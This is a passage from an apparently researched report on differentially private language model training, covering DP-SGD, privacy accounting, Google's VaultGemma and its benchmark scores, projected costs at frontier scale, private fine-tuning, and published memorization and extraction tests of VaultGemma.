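
Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the method in its usual form. They first considered training a model normally and adding noise to the finished weights. But nobody can calculate precisely how much one example affects the end of a long training run, so the noise would have to cover the worst case and would ruin the model. Their method limits each example's influence at every step instead:

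1. The program includes each training sequence in the batch at random, with the same small probability q, so the batch size varies.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every sequence in the batch.
3. It clips these gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a set length C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size, and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients. To the total for each weight, it adds a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ × C, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
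5. It divides the result by the expected batch size.
6. It updates the weights with this noisy average.

The proof depends on clipping, which ensures that adding or removing one sequence changes the total in step 4 by at most C. Noise of a similar size then makes the change hard to detect. C is difficult to choose because a low value distorts the average by shrinking many gradients, while a high value requires more noise. *Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) found that raising C helped when the guarantee was loose, because there was little noise to begin with.

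Private training is slow because step 2 needs a separate gradient for each example, while ordinary training computes only the batch's average gradient in one operation. Ponomareva and colleagues call computing these separate gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) describes the software Google built to compute them efficiently, and VaultGemma's training used parts of it.

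### From noise to ε

Each training step reveals a little about the sequences in its batch. An accounting program combines these small privacy losses into one ε and δ for the whole run. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability with a given sequence in the data and its probability without that sequence. The program calculates how likely the total loss is to be large, and uses that to find the δ for any chosen ε.

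The simplest way to bound the total ε of a training run is to add up the ε of every step, but this greatly overstates the total because the random losses partly cancel out. Much of the progress in private training has come from tighter accounting, which lets a developer reach the same ε with less noise. For 10,000 steps with a noise multiplier of 4, a 1% chance that any example enters a batch, and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues got an ε of 1.26 with their own method and 9.34 with the best earlier rule. Newer programs track the whole probability distribution of the privacy loss. For a million examples, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1, Ponomareva and colleagues report that this gives an ε of 0.59 after one pass through the data and 4.62 after 100 passes.

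Random sampling accounts for much of VaultGemma's privacy guarantee. Each sequence had about a one in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch. Over 100,000 training steps, a sequence entered about four batches on average, and about 1.7% of sequences never entered one. If Google had instead gone through the data four times in a fixed order with the same noise, the standard formula for that case would give an ε of about 25 at VaultGemma's δ, compared with 2 under random sampling.

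Most training programs shuffle the data and take batches in order instead of sampling at random, and developers have often trained this way while reporting the ε for random sampling. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, show that the true ε can then be considerably higher. They compared the two approaches on 46 million records of clicks on online advertisements. With equal noise, the models were about equally good. They then compared the approaches at the same privacy guarantee, giving shuffling the least noise it could need, which favors shuffling. Shuffling still produced worse models at strict guarantees, though slightly better ones at very loose guarantees.

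Random batches vary in size, but the chips need a fixed size, so Chua and colleagues pad small batches with blank examples and truncate large ones. They add a term to δ to account for the truncation. VaultGemma's chips had room for 524,288 sequences per step, and the expected batch size was 517,989. The batch size typically varied by only about 720, so a batch almost never overflowed.

The accounting also assumes that an attacker sees the noisy gradient from every step. A real attacker usually has only the final weights, but Chua and colleagues cite a proof that hiding the intermediate steps doesn't improve the guarantee in general.

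### Why private training needs large batches

The noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/B for each weight, where B is the expected batch size. The average can't be longer than C, and it is usually much shorter because the gradients from different sequences partly cancel. To compare the noise with the average gradient, we need the noise's length across all the weights. This is √(number of weights) times the standard deviation for each weight, or about 31,600 times for a billion weights.

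The table compares three batch sizes for a model of VaultGemma's size, all with the same ε and δ and 100,000 steps. The first two noise multipliers are rough calculations, and the third is the one Google used.

| Sequences per batch | Noise multiplier σ | Length of the noise in the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.4 | about 12 × C |
| 30,000 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 × C |
| 517,989 | 0.614 | about 0.04 × C |

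With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the noise is at least 12 times longer than the gradient it hides, while with 517,989 it is about 4% of the gradient's greatest possible length. A smaller batch allows a lower noise multiplier because each sequence is less likely to be in it, but the reduction is small. When the noise is already low, a sequence that enters a batch is poorly hidden, and the protection from sampling weakens quickly.

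These lengths make the noise look more harmful than it is. The noise spreads evenly over every direction in which the weights can move, while the useful part of the gradient lies mostly in a few. *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) found that the gradient in a small image classifier effectively occupied about 11 directions before the noise was added and about 197 after. The strongest direction can remain recoverable even when the noise is longer than the gradient overall.

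Gradients also shrink as a model improves, while the noise stays the same. *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021) therefore increased the batch size from about 262,000 to a million examples over 7,500 steps. This matched the accuracy of a fixed large batch with less computation.

The benefit of larger batches levels off once the noise multiplier is well above 1. According to *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020), a batch four times as large then needs twice the noise multiplier for the same privacy guarantee and number of passes over the data, so the noise in each averaged gradient halves. But training takes a quarter as many steps, and each must be four times as large to move the model as far, so the total noise stays the same. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024) prove in *Subsampling is not Magic* that this holds for any batch size in the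 limit of many steps. The remaining benefit of a larger batch is that it represents the data better. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was only 0.614, so larger batches still reduced the noise itself.

### VaultGemma's scores

Google trained VaultGemma on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, an earlier family of models trained without differential privacy. The mixture contains 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web pages, code and scientific articles. Training used 2,048 TPU chips, each processing four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. Google chose the batch size and number of steps using scaling laws for private training, which predicted the final loss to within 1%.

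The engineers also cut the sequence length to 1,024 tokens, which freed computation for larger batches but limited VaultGemma's context to about 1,000 tokens. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a limit of 32,000 tokens for Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size.

*VaultGemma* compares the two models with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. The guessing column shows the score for choosing among the options at random.

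| Benchmark | What it tests | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | Harder school science questions | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-E | Easier school science questions | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible continuations of short texts | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
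| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma loses the most on TriviaQA, where it gets little more than a quarter of Gemma 3's score. On ARC-C it is barely better than guessing. Its BoolQ score is the same as a model could get by always answering "yes", which is correct for about 62% of the questions. The smallest loss is on SIQA, where Gemma 3 isn't far above guessing.

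Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. That seems slightly generous, because VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by 13 points on ARC-C and 9 on HellaSwag and is clearly ahead only on TriviaQA. GPT-2 has 50% more weights, but it is also six years older, and Google had much better training data by 2025.

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B also reflects differences other than private training. Google trained Gemma 3 partly to imitate a larger model's predictions (distillation), and used a newer design and more multilingual data. The cleanest comparison would be with an ordinary model of VaultGemma's exact size, design and data, which Google did not include.

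When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it described the model as, to its knowledge, the largest and best-performing open model trained from the start with differential privacy. No larger or better one seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though a company could have trained one without announcing it. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, June 2026), written by one of VaultGemma's developers, still used the model as its example of private training at production scale.

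### What the training cost in compute

Google's technical report doesn't total the computation, but its settings imply a figure. Over the whole run, the model processed about

517,989 × 1,024 × 100,000 ≈ 5.3 × 10¹³ tokens,

or 53 trillion. That is about four passes through the data and 53,000 tokens for each weight. A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per weight per token. For VaultGemma that comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

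A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight. It goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which presents a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under this rule, training a model with N weights takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. VaultGemma's 3.2 × 10²³ operations could therefore have trained an ordinary model of roughly 50 billion weights on about a trillion tokens. This is an estimate from the published settings, not a figure from Google.

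The comparison with a 50-billion-weight model is somewhat unfair, because developers now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight to improve them without increasing the compute needed to run them. Llama 3 8B received about 1,900 tokens per weight and Gemma 3 1B about 2,000. VaultGemma used about 27 times as many tokens as Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size, and still scored lower on every benchmark. The formula leaves out the extra computation for clipping, which would make VaultGemma look worse, and the larger model that Gemma 3 1B learned to imitate, which would make VaultGemma look better.

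A developer with a fixed amount of computation could train either VaultGemma or a much larger ordinary model, so the benchmark table's comparison with Gemma 3 1B understates the performance lost to differential privacy.

### Factual accuracy

The weak TriviaQA score fits a broader pattern. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write Wikipedia articles from their titles. FactScore, an automated method, then split each text into single claims and used another model to check them against the real article. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

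| Articles | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma, although it has twice as many weights. VaultGemma made more false claims than either of the ordinary Gemma models in all three groups, and the differences were statistically significant. On the science articles, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included them and GPT-2's can't have, because they date from after 2020.

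The relative loss here is about a fifth, smaller than on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that a model writing freely can make general claims that are easy to get right, while a trivia question requires a specific name or date.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested private fine-tuning, in which the privacy guarantee covers only the later training. They trained GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that were not in its original data. On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning, the share rose only to 33.8% at ε = 16 and fell to 31.6% at ε = 8, a drop that may be chance. Human raters checked 30 of the topics. In the better half, they judged that the source article supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably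 damage what GPT-J already knew.

The private models often had lower loss on the test articles than the ordinary model did, but the articles they wrote were less accurate. Google's scaling laws predict this kind of loss, so a private model that reaches its predicted loss could still be worse at facts than one would expect from that loss.

Noise seems to cause errors partly by making a model less sure of everything. Ramesh and colleagues counted how many candidate next tokens it took to cover 90% of the probability. The count was higher for private models and grew as ε fell. A model that spreads its probability more widely picks a wrong name more often. A very simple word-pair model trained on invented facts also generated more false statements as they added more noise.

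### Rare facts

Differential privacy, by design, makes a fact that appears in only one training sequence the hardest for a model to learn. The *VaultGemma* announcement describes the model as essentially not knowing such a fact, though it can generally supply one that occurs in many sequences. The first claim is probably accurate in practice, but it is stronger than the theorem supports, since ε = 2 still allows one sequence to make an outcome about seven times as likely.

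A rough calculation shows why. In any one direction of weight change, the noise from 100,000 steps adds up to about 0.614 × √100,000 × C, or 194C. A single sequence enters about four batches, so it can push the weights by at most about 4C in total, and nearly 50 sequences would have to push in exactly the same direction to match the noise. This treats training as a simple sum, but later gradients correct some of the earlier noise, so the true number could be quite different.

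Ramesh and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by training GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a made-up country, each repeated between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. A GPT-2 model starting from random weights learned nothing at any ε of practical interest.

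The paper gives two different thresholds for the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, 7 repetitions in one place and 30 in another, and it tested only five facts at each number of repetitions. The thresholds also don't apply to VaultGemma, which still answers some trivia questions despite its stricter ε. Small experiments use small batches, so their noise is far larger relative to the gradient. The need for more repetitions under stricter guarantees probably does carry over.

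Private training may also reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. In Feldman's calculation, the same guarantee added more than twice as much error for the subgroup with fewer examples, and this would apply to dialects, small languages and local subjects. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) proposes a way to correct such unequal losses in DP-SGD. VaultGemma's published scores aren't broken down by group, so they don't show how its losses differ between groups.

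The privacy guarantee itself doesn't seem to require losses this large. At ε = 2, the private lookup table described earlier, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to e^(ε × count), would retain a fact stated in seven separate sequences about 98% of the time, even with 22,000 possible answers. Many trivia answers probably occur in far more than seven of VaultGemma's 12.7 billion sequences, yet VaultGemma still misses almost nine questions in ten. The lookup table's task is easier, because the entry for each example is fixed in advance, while a neural network stores all its facts in the same weights and DP-SGD adds noise to every one of them. But the comparison suggests that much of the lost knowledge comes from DP-SGD, and that a better private training method could reduce the loss without increasing ε.

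## Projecting the cost to frontier scale

VaultGemma has 1 billion weights, while the largest models of 2026 probably have trillions. No developer has published a differentially private training run near that size, so every figure for a private frontier model is an extrapolation. The best starting point is *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, in which McKenna, Huang and colleagues measured how model size, training length and noise together determine loss.

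### Fitting the scaling laws

McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, in sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million weights. The training data was about 3.3 billion words, split into 512-token sequences. They trained each size at 18 noise levels and once without noise, for up to 128,000 steps, and recorded the loss every 100 steps.

They set the noise by choosing the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise multiplier divided by the batch size. They assumed that the loss depends on the batch size mainly through this ratio, so they could train with batches of 1,024 sequences and predict the results of training with much larger ones.

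They used these runs to fit a function that predicts the loss from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio. Given ε, a compute budget and the number of contributors, a program goes through the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use up the compute. It calculates the noise-batch ratio that ε requires for each combination and picks the one with the lowest predicted loss.

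### What the laws predict

For the same compute, the best private model is at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary model. At 10²² operations, the best size is about 100 million weights with privacy and 10 billion without. For ε between 1 and 10, a private model needs between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per weight, while an ordinary model needs about 20. VaultGemma used 53,000. With ten million contributors and 10¹⁹ operations, the ordinary ratio suggests a model of roughly 300 million weights, but the predicted loss of a private model about that size was very poor at most values of ε.

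Extra compute also stops helping at some point, which doesn't happen in ordinary scaling laws. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put that point near 10²⁰ operations in their main text and at 5.2 × 10²¹ in an appendix. Both figures are for a model with 110 to 130 million weights. To lower the loss further, the developer needs more contributors or a larger ε. The table gives the predicted loss once extra compute has stopped helping.

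| Contributors | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 |

With ten times as many contributors, ε can be 16 times smaller at almost the same loss. For example, ten million contributors at ε = 64 and 100 million at ε = 4 both give a loss of 1.66. With a billion contributors, the loss hardly depends on ε, although this may be partly because the fit can't evaluate models above about 780 million weights.

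McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well would take about a billion contributors, an ε near 10 and 10²³ operations. For that much compute, ordinary scaling laws would suggest about 20 billion weights and two billion examples. The billion-weight figure is rough, since their appendix gives a best size of 330 million weights at similar settings, but they also found that many configurations come close to the lowest loss.

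A "contributor" here is one privacy unit that supplies one sequence. Web text easily provides a billion units if each is a sequence, since that is only about half a trillion tokens, but if each is a person, a billion units is an eighth of the world's population.

### Extending VaultGemma's settings

With VaultGemma's noise multiplier and batch size, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 0.04 × C, where C is the clipping limit. That length grows with the square root of the number of weights, so at a trillion weights, with everything else unchanged, it would be about 1.2 × C, which is more than the average gradient's maximum length of C.

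Larger batches could only partly offset this. At a fixed noise multiplier, a batch √1,000, or about 32, times as large (16.4 million sequences) would restore VaultGemma's level at a trillion weights. But with the same data, a larger batch needs a higher noise multiplier to keep ε at 2. By a rough calculation, the multiplier would rise to about 1.4, and the noise would still be about 0.09 × C long. With VaultGemma's data, number of steps and guarantee, the noise would not fall below about 0.075 × C, twice VaultGemma's level, even if every step used the whole dataset. Raising ε to 10 would lower this minimum to about 0.017 × C, but would also remove most of the protection for short secrets.

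The remaining option is to increase the data along with the batch, which keeps the noise multiplier and the guarantee the same. The table extrapolates from VaultGemma this way, with 100,000 steps and 1,024-token sequences throughout.

| Weights | Noise with VaultGemma's batch | Batch that restores 0.04 × C | Training data needed (tokens) | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.04 × C | 0.52 million | 13 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
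| 10 billion | 0.12 × C | 1.6 million | 41 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 billion | 0.4 × C | 5.2 million | 130 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × C | 16.4 million | 411 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| 10 trillion | 3.8 × C | 52 million | 1,300 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁹ |

### Frontier compute and the supply of text

Epoch AI, which tracks training runs, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers now rarely disclose these figures, so estimates for newer models are indirect. Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* (2026) uses data-center power and chip speeds to estimate about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest 2026 models, with 160 trillion training tokens.

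Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text is equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already allows for some repeated passes. They expected developers to use it all between 2026 and 2032. Nesov assumes 200 trillion distinct tokens, about half of them text.

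A private model with a trillion weights would therefore need about 20 times the compute of the largest known run, and more text than the central estimate of the total stock. Fivefold annual growth in compute would close the first gap in about two years, but it wouldn't produce more text, and by then a developer could spend the same compute on a much larger ordinary model. A private model with 100 billion weights looks feasible today in both compute and text. With Nesov's compute figure, the limit is a private model with about 250 billion weights, trained on 200 trillion tokens. Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, the same compute could train an ordinary model with about 3 trillion weights. The private model would be about 13 times smaller, which is close to what the scaling laws predict.

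Mixture-of-experts models fare worse because their extra weights increase the noise in private training. Each token passes through only some of the weights, which saves computation, but DP-SGD adds noise to all of them. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 have about 10 trillion weights, of which each token uses about 1.3 trillion.

### Why the projection may be wrong

The projection may be much too pessimistic, because the length of the noise vector overstates the damage when the useful gradient lies in only a few directions. If the number of those directions grows more slowly than the number of weights, so does the damage.

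The BERT experiments offer some support for this. In an appendix, McKenna and colleagues fitted a formula in which the extra loss from noise, at a fixed noise-batch ratio, grows only as the 0.07th power of model size. Going from a billion to a trillion weights would then make that loss about 1.6 times larger, while the length of the noise would grow 32 times. They call one step of the formula not very principled and don't use it for their main results, and they fitted it to models of at most 778 million weights. But if the formula is even roughly right, the table's batch sizes are far larger than necessary. Better optimizers and tighter privacy accounting could reduce the cost further.

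The projection could also be too optimistic. The scaling laws assume that only the noise-batch ratio matters, but a check on the smallest model only partly supported this. At the same moderately high ratio, training with 128 sequences per step reached a loss of 3.59, while training with 8,192 reached 4.06. The difference was smaller in a larger model, and McKenna and colleagues could not explain it. If it persists at scale, huge batches will help less than the laws predict. In addition, Ramesh and colleagues found that loss understates the harm to factual accuracy.

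Context length is another problem. VaultGemma was trained on 1,024-token sequences, and frontier models handle far longer inputs. If a developer trained on 32,768-token sequences with the same number of tokens per batch, each batch would contain 1/32 as many sequences, and the noise in the average gradient would be 32 times as large, but each privacy unit would cover more text. A developer could perhaps do most of the training on short sequences and only a little on long ones, but how much usefulness the model would lose is unknown.

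### Repeated, rewritten and model-written data

Developers reuse their best data because there isn't enough of it, and how they reuse it affects the differential privacy guarantee. VaultGemma's ε of 2 already covers repeated passes over the same sequence, but not extra copies of a document in the training mixture. Seven copies of a short document raise its generic ε to 14.

A developer could instead keep the document as one unit and make it seven times as likely to enter each batch. A rough calculation with VaultGemma's noise gives an ε of about 5 for such a document, far better than 14. The developer would have to report different guarantees for different sources, and the best writing, which includes many books and news articles, would get the weakest guarantee.

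Developers can also get more training tokens from the same text by rewriting it with a language model. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists rephrasing among the methods behind a training run of 15.5 trillion tokens and reports that it worked better than plain repetition. If the developer tracks which document each version came from, all versions of a document can form a single privacy unit, and the program draws one of them whenever it samples that unit. McKenna and colleagues say their predictions should be more reliable for rewritten text than for plain repetition, because their experiments used each sequence at most once.

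Text that a model writes without a source document is harder to assign to a unit. If the model that wrote it had a privacy guarantee, that guarantee covers the text, and training on it reveals nothing further about the original data. But an ordinary model may have memorized a passage and repeated it in thousands of outputs. Each output would count as a separate unit, so the generic bound for the passage would be vacuous. The same problem affects distillation from an ordinary model.

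In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The natural privacy unit is the task together with all its attempts. This works if the training program computes and clips one gradient per task, unless it scores each attempt relative to the average of the whole batch, because one task then changes the gradients of the others and the proof no longer holds. For human ratings, the unit is probably the rater. Copying is a smaller concern than in pretraining because the model mostly trains on its own output, but text it memorized in pretraining can reappear in its attempts, and rewards can reinforce it.

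### Private fine-tuning after ordinary pretraining

The usual way to avoid these costs is to pretrain a model without privacy and apply DP-SGD only to later training on sensitive data. Kerrigan, Slack and Tuyls (2020) ran an early test of this in *Differentially Private Language Models Benefit from Public Pre-training*. They trained a small network on a public collection of American English and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 Reddit comments. Perplexity on new comments was 1,585 before fine-tuning, 1,473 after private fine-tuning at ε = 9.75, and 1,038 after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning reduced the loss about a sixth as much as ordinary fine-tuning did. This was still better than training privately on the comments alone, which produced useless networks.

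Larger pretrained models made the method practical. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review, reports only modest drops in performance when researchers privately fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) reports that, on a writing task scored by overlap with a human-written reference, GPT-2 scored 65.7 with ordinary training and 15.5 with private training from scratch at ε = 3.

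Private fine-tuning also avoids most of the scaling problem. A developer can freeze the model and train a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. The length of the noise vector then depends on the number of added weights, so training 10 million of them in a trillion-weight model makes it about 300 times shorter than training the whole model would. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports further gains from choosing which parts of the model receive the noisy updates.

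*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dependence on model size. At each step, its program picks a random direction for the weights, independently of the data, and measures whether moving that way raises or lowers the loss. Only the sign of that change depends on the private data, so the noise protects a single bit. The guarantee is a form of PAC privacy, which here hides which random half of the records the program used. On models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, a version that reveals nothing about this choice scored within 2 points of the same method without privacy on tests of sentiment and reading comprehension. That baseline may be weaker than ordinary training, because each step tests only one random direction. As with PAC-private text generation, the guarantee doesn't bound copying.

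Other results are less encouraging. For Wikipedia articles on science topics, Ramesh and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning raised GPT-J's share of correct claims from 52.1% to 56.1%, while private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it to 53.6%. Private fine-tuning therefore kept about two fifths of the gain, compared with about a fifth for AI products that did not exist when GPT-J was trained. The differences are small relative to the uncertainty, but they suggest that private fine-tuning works best on subjects a model already knows.

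For verbatim memorization, the main limitation is that the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Sinha, who presents a workflow for companies that want to fine-tune Google's models, defines the threat as extraction of that data. A hospital can use this method to limit what a model reveals about its patients, but the method does not stop the model from reproducing *Harry Potter* if it memorized the book in pretraining. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

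### Protecting only part of the training data

A developer could also mix the two kinds of training, using ordinary updates for text that needs no protection and noisy ones for the rest. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (2023) proposes comparing any such method with two simple alternatives: discarding the sensitive data and training normally on what remains, or treating all the data as sensitive. The mixed method is worth using only if it beats both.

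Books would be an obvious candidate for the protected part. The roughly 200,000 books in Books3 would fill about 26 million sequences, at 130 sequences per book. That is too few to train a good private model from scratch, according to the scaling laws, but may be enough to improve a model that has already learned English from other text. The guarantee would cover each sequence only to the extent that its text doesn't also appear in the unprotected part. It would help least with famous books, because fans and reviewers have already copied much of their text to the open web.

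Private data that developers currently can't use may be a better case. Villalobos and colleagues think developers are unlikely to train on instant messages at scale, partly for legal reasons. A guarantee might make some of that text usable. The right comparison would then be with a model not trained on it, so even a noisy update could be an improvement.

### Whether public web text needs protection

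Both of these cheaper methods treat most web text as public and leave it unprotected. In *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2024) doubt that training on scraped web data should count as privacy-preserving, and warn that advertising such models as private could harm people and erode trust in differential privacy. A web page may contain a phone number that someone else posted, or a message whose author expected only a few readers. Anyone can read these, but the people concerned may not have agreed to have a model repeat them.

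One possible answer is to pretrain on data that isn't sensitive. *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* argues that developers can usually get lightly curated pretraining text cheaply from the public domain, and *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* suggests using data from volunteers. Either source would meet the objection, but neither seems likely to supply the trillions of tokens that large models use. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* accepts the objection and concludes that developers should apply differential privacy to pretraining as well. A developer can also name the data that the guarantee covers, as Sinha does, which corrects the misleading label but doesn't reduce memorization of web text.

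Tramèr and colleagues also question how useful public pretraining is for sensitive data. Common benchmarks may resemble web text much more than medical records do, so good scores on them may not carry over. The theoretical replies are fairly strong. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (2023) proves that for some natural tasks, public data is necessary and sufficient for accurate private training, even when it differs from the private data. Its explanation is that training must first find a good region of weights and then settle within it, and public data can handle the first phase. In a simpler setting, private linear regression, learning a small set of shared features from public data reduces the number of private examples needed. These proofs show that pretraining can help with unfamiliar data, but they don't guarantee that it will help with a particular hospital's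 records. The weaker gains on new AI products in Ramesh and colleagues' experiment also lend the objection some support.

Their last concern is that the pretrained models that help most are too large for people to run on their own devices, so users would have to send private text to a company to benefit from a "private" model. Downloadable models weaken this objection for organizations with their own servers, but hardly for someone with only a phone.

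## Testing models that carry a guarantee

VaultGemma comes with a proof that its memorization is limited, and two teams have measured how much it memorized. Google's engineers found no memorization, while researchers at the University of Illinois got the model to complete 7.6% of their test passages word for word. Both results are consistent with the proof, because the teams tested very different passages.

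### Two tests of VaultGemma

According to *VaultGemma*, Google's engineers ran the prefix test on about a million training passages, spread evenly across the data sources, and found no exact or approximate matches. Every non-private Gemma model showed some memorization. Newer ones showed less, which Google attributes to changes in design and training, but VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe.

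If the passages had been a random sample, zero matches in a million would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about three passages in a million are extractable. VaultGemma's training data contains 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to about 390,000 could still be extractable. Most of the sampled passages probably occur only once, and ordinary models of this size rarely memorize such passages. The test therefore shows little about text repeated many times, where the guarantee is weakest.

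Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested exactly that kind of text. They took 15,000 passages from a public benchmark based on the Pile, which had to meet these conditions:

- The full 100-token passage occurs at least five times in the Pile.
- Its first 50 tokens have only one continuation there.
- Some prompt leads a model to produce the ending.
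- The ending is not already in the prompt and does not just repeat a few tokens.

Converting the text to VaultGemma's vocabulary left 14,460 usable passages. The prefix test used greedy decoding for each model. For VaultGemma and Gemma 2 2B, five continuations were also sampled at moderate randomness, and the one closest to the original text was kept.

| Model | Exact match | Within 10% edit distance | Exact match in five tries |
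|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not given |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not given |

Extra tries raised the exact-match rate by 29% for VaultGemma and 25% for Gemma 2 2B, so private training gave no added protection against repeated attempts. Private training helped more with longer text. When the ending was 75 tokens long, VaultGemma completed 4.3% of the passages, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B.

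Diwan and colleagues also looked for personal details in VaultGemma's replies. They sent it 200 prompts such as "You can call Sarah at", made from six templates and ten common first names, and searched the web for the details it gave. Two replies matched real people, and one of them gave a full name, the correct employer and a real email address. The team could not confirm that any of this was in the training data. The two matches could be one reply counted twice, because six templates and ten names make only 60 different prompts, and greedy decoding normally gives the same reply to the same prompt. A common name combined with an employer's web address can also fit a real person by chance.

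### Why the guarantee still holds

By the group-privacy rule derived earlier, a 50-token passage that nobody could guess and that occurs in exactly five of VaultGemma's training sequences has at most a 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ chance of extraction, or about one in 2.6 million. If all 14,460 passages were like this, the expected number of completions would be at most 0.0055. VaultGemma completed about 1,100. Under the same assumption, the chance of training a model that completes that many would be below one in 200,000.

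Many of the passages must therefore have occurred in more than five training sequences or have been predictable from other text, and both are likely. VaultGemma's training data is dozens of times larger than the Pile, and Google could draw the same document up to seven times, so a passage with five copies in the Pile could easily have had dozens in VaultGemma's data. The generic rule gives no limit for passages with 13 or more copies. In one of the published examples, VaultGemma completed the second half of a SHA-384 hash, a string of random-looking characters that identifies a file. Nobody can guess such a string, but web pages and code that use the same software often contain the same hash. Other passages, such as software licenses, have many near-copies, which also weaken the guarantee.

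Che and colleagues prove that an extraction test can refute a privacy claim only if its success rate exceeds what the claimed ε allows, given how easily someone could guess the text without the copies in question. For five copies, VaultGemma's ε is effectively 10. A success rate of 7.6% would contradict that only if the chance of guessing the passages were below about one in 290,000. The Illinois team did not measure how guessable the passages were and could not count the copies in Google's data. They accept that VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover repeated text.

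### How much private training helped

VaultGemma completed about 30% fewer passages than either Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B. Diwan and colleagues credit private training for this, but neither comparison isolates its effect.

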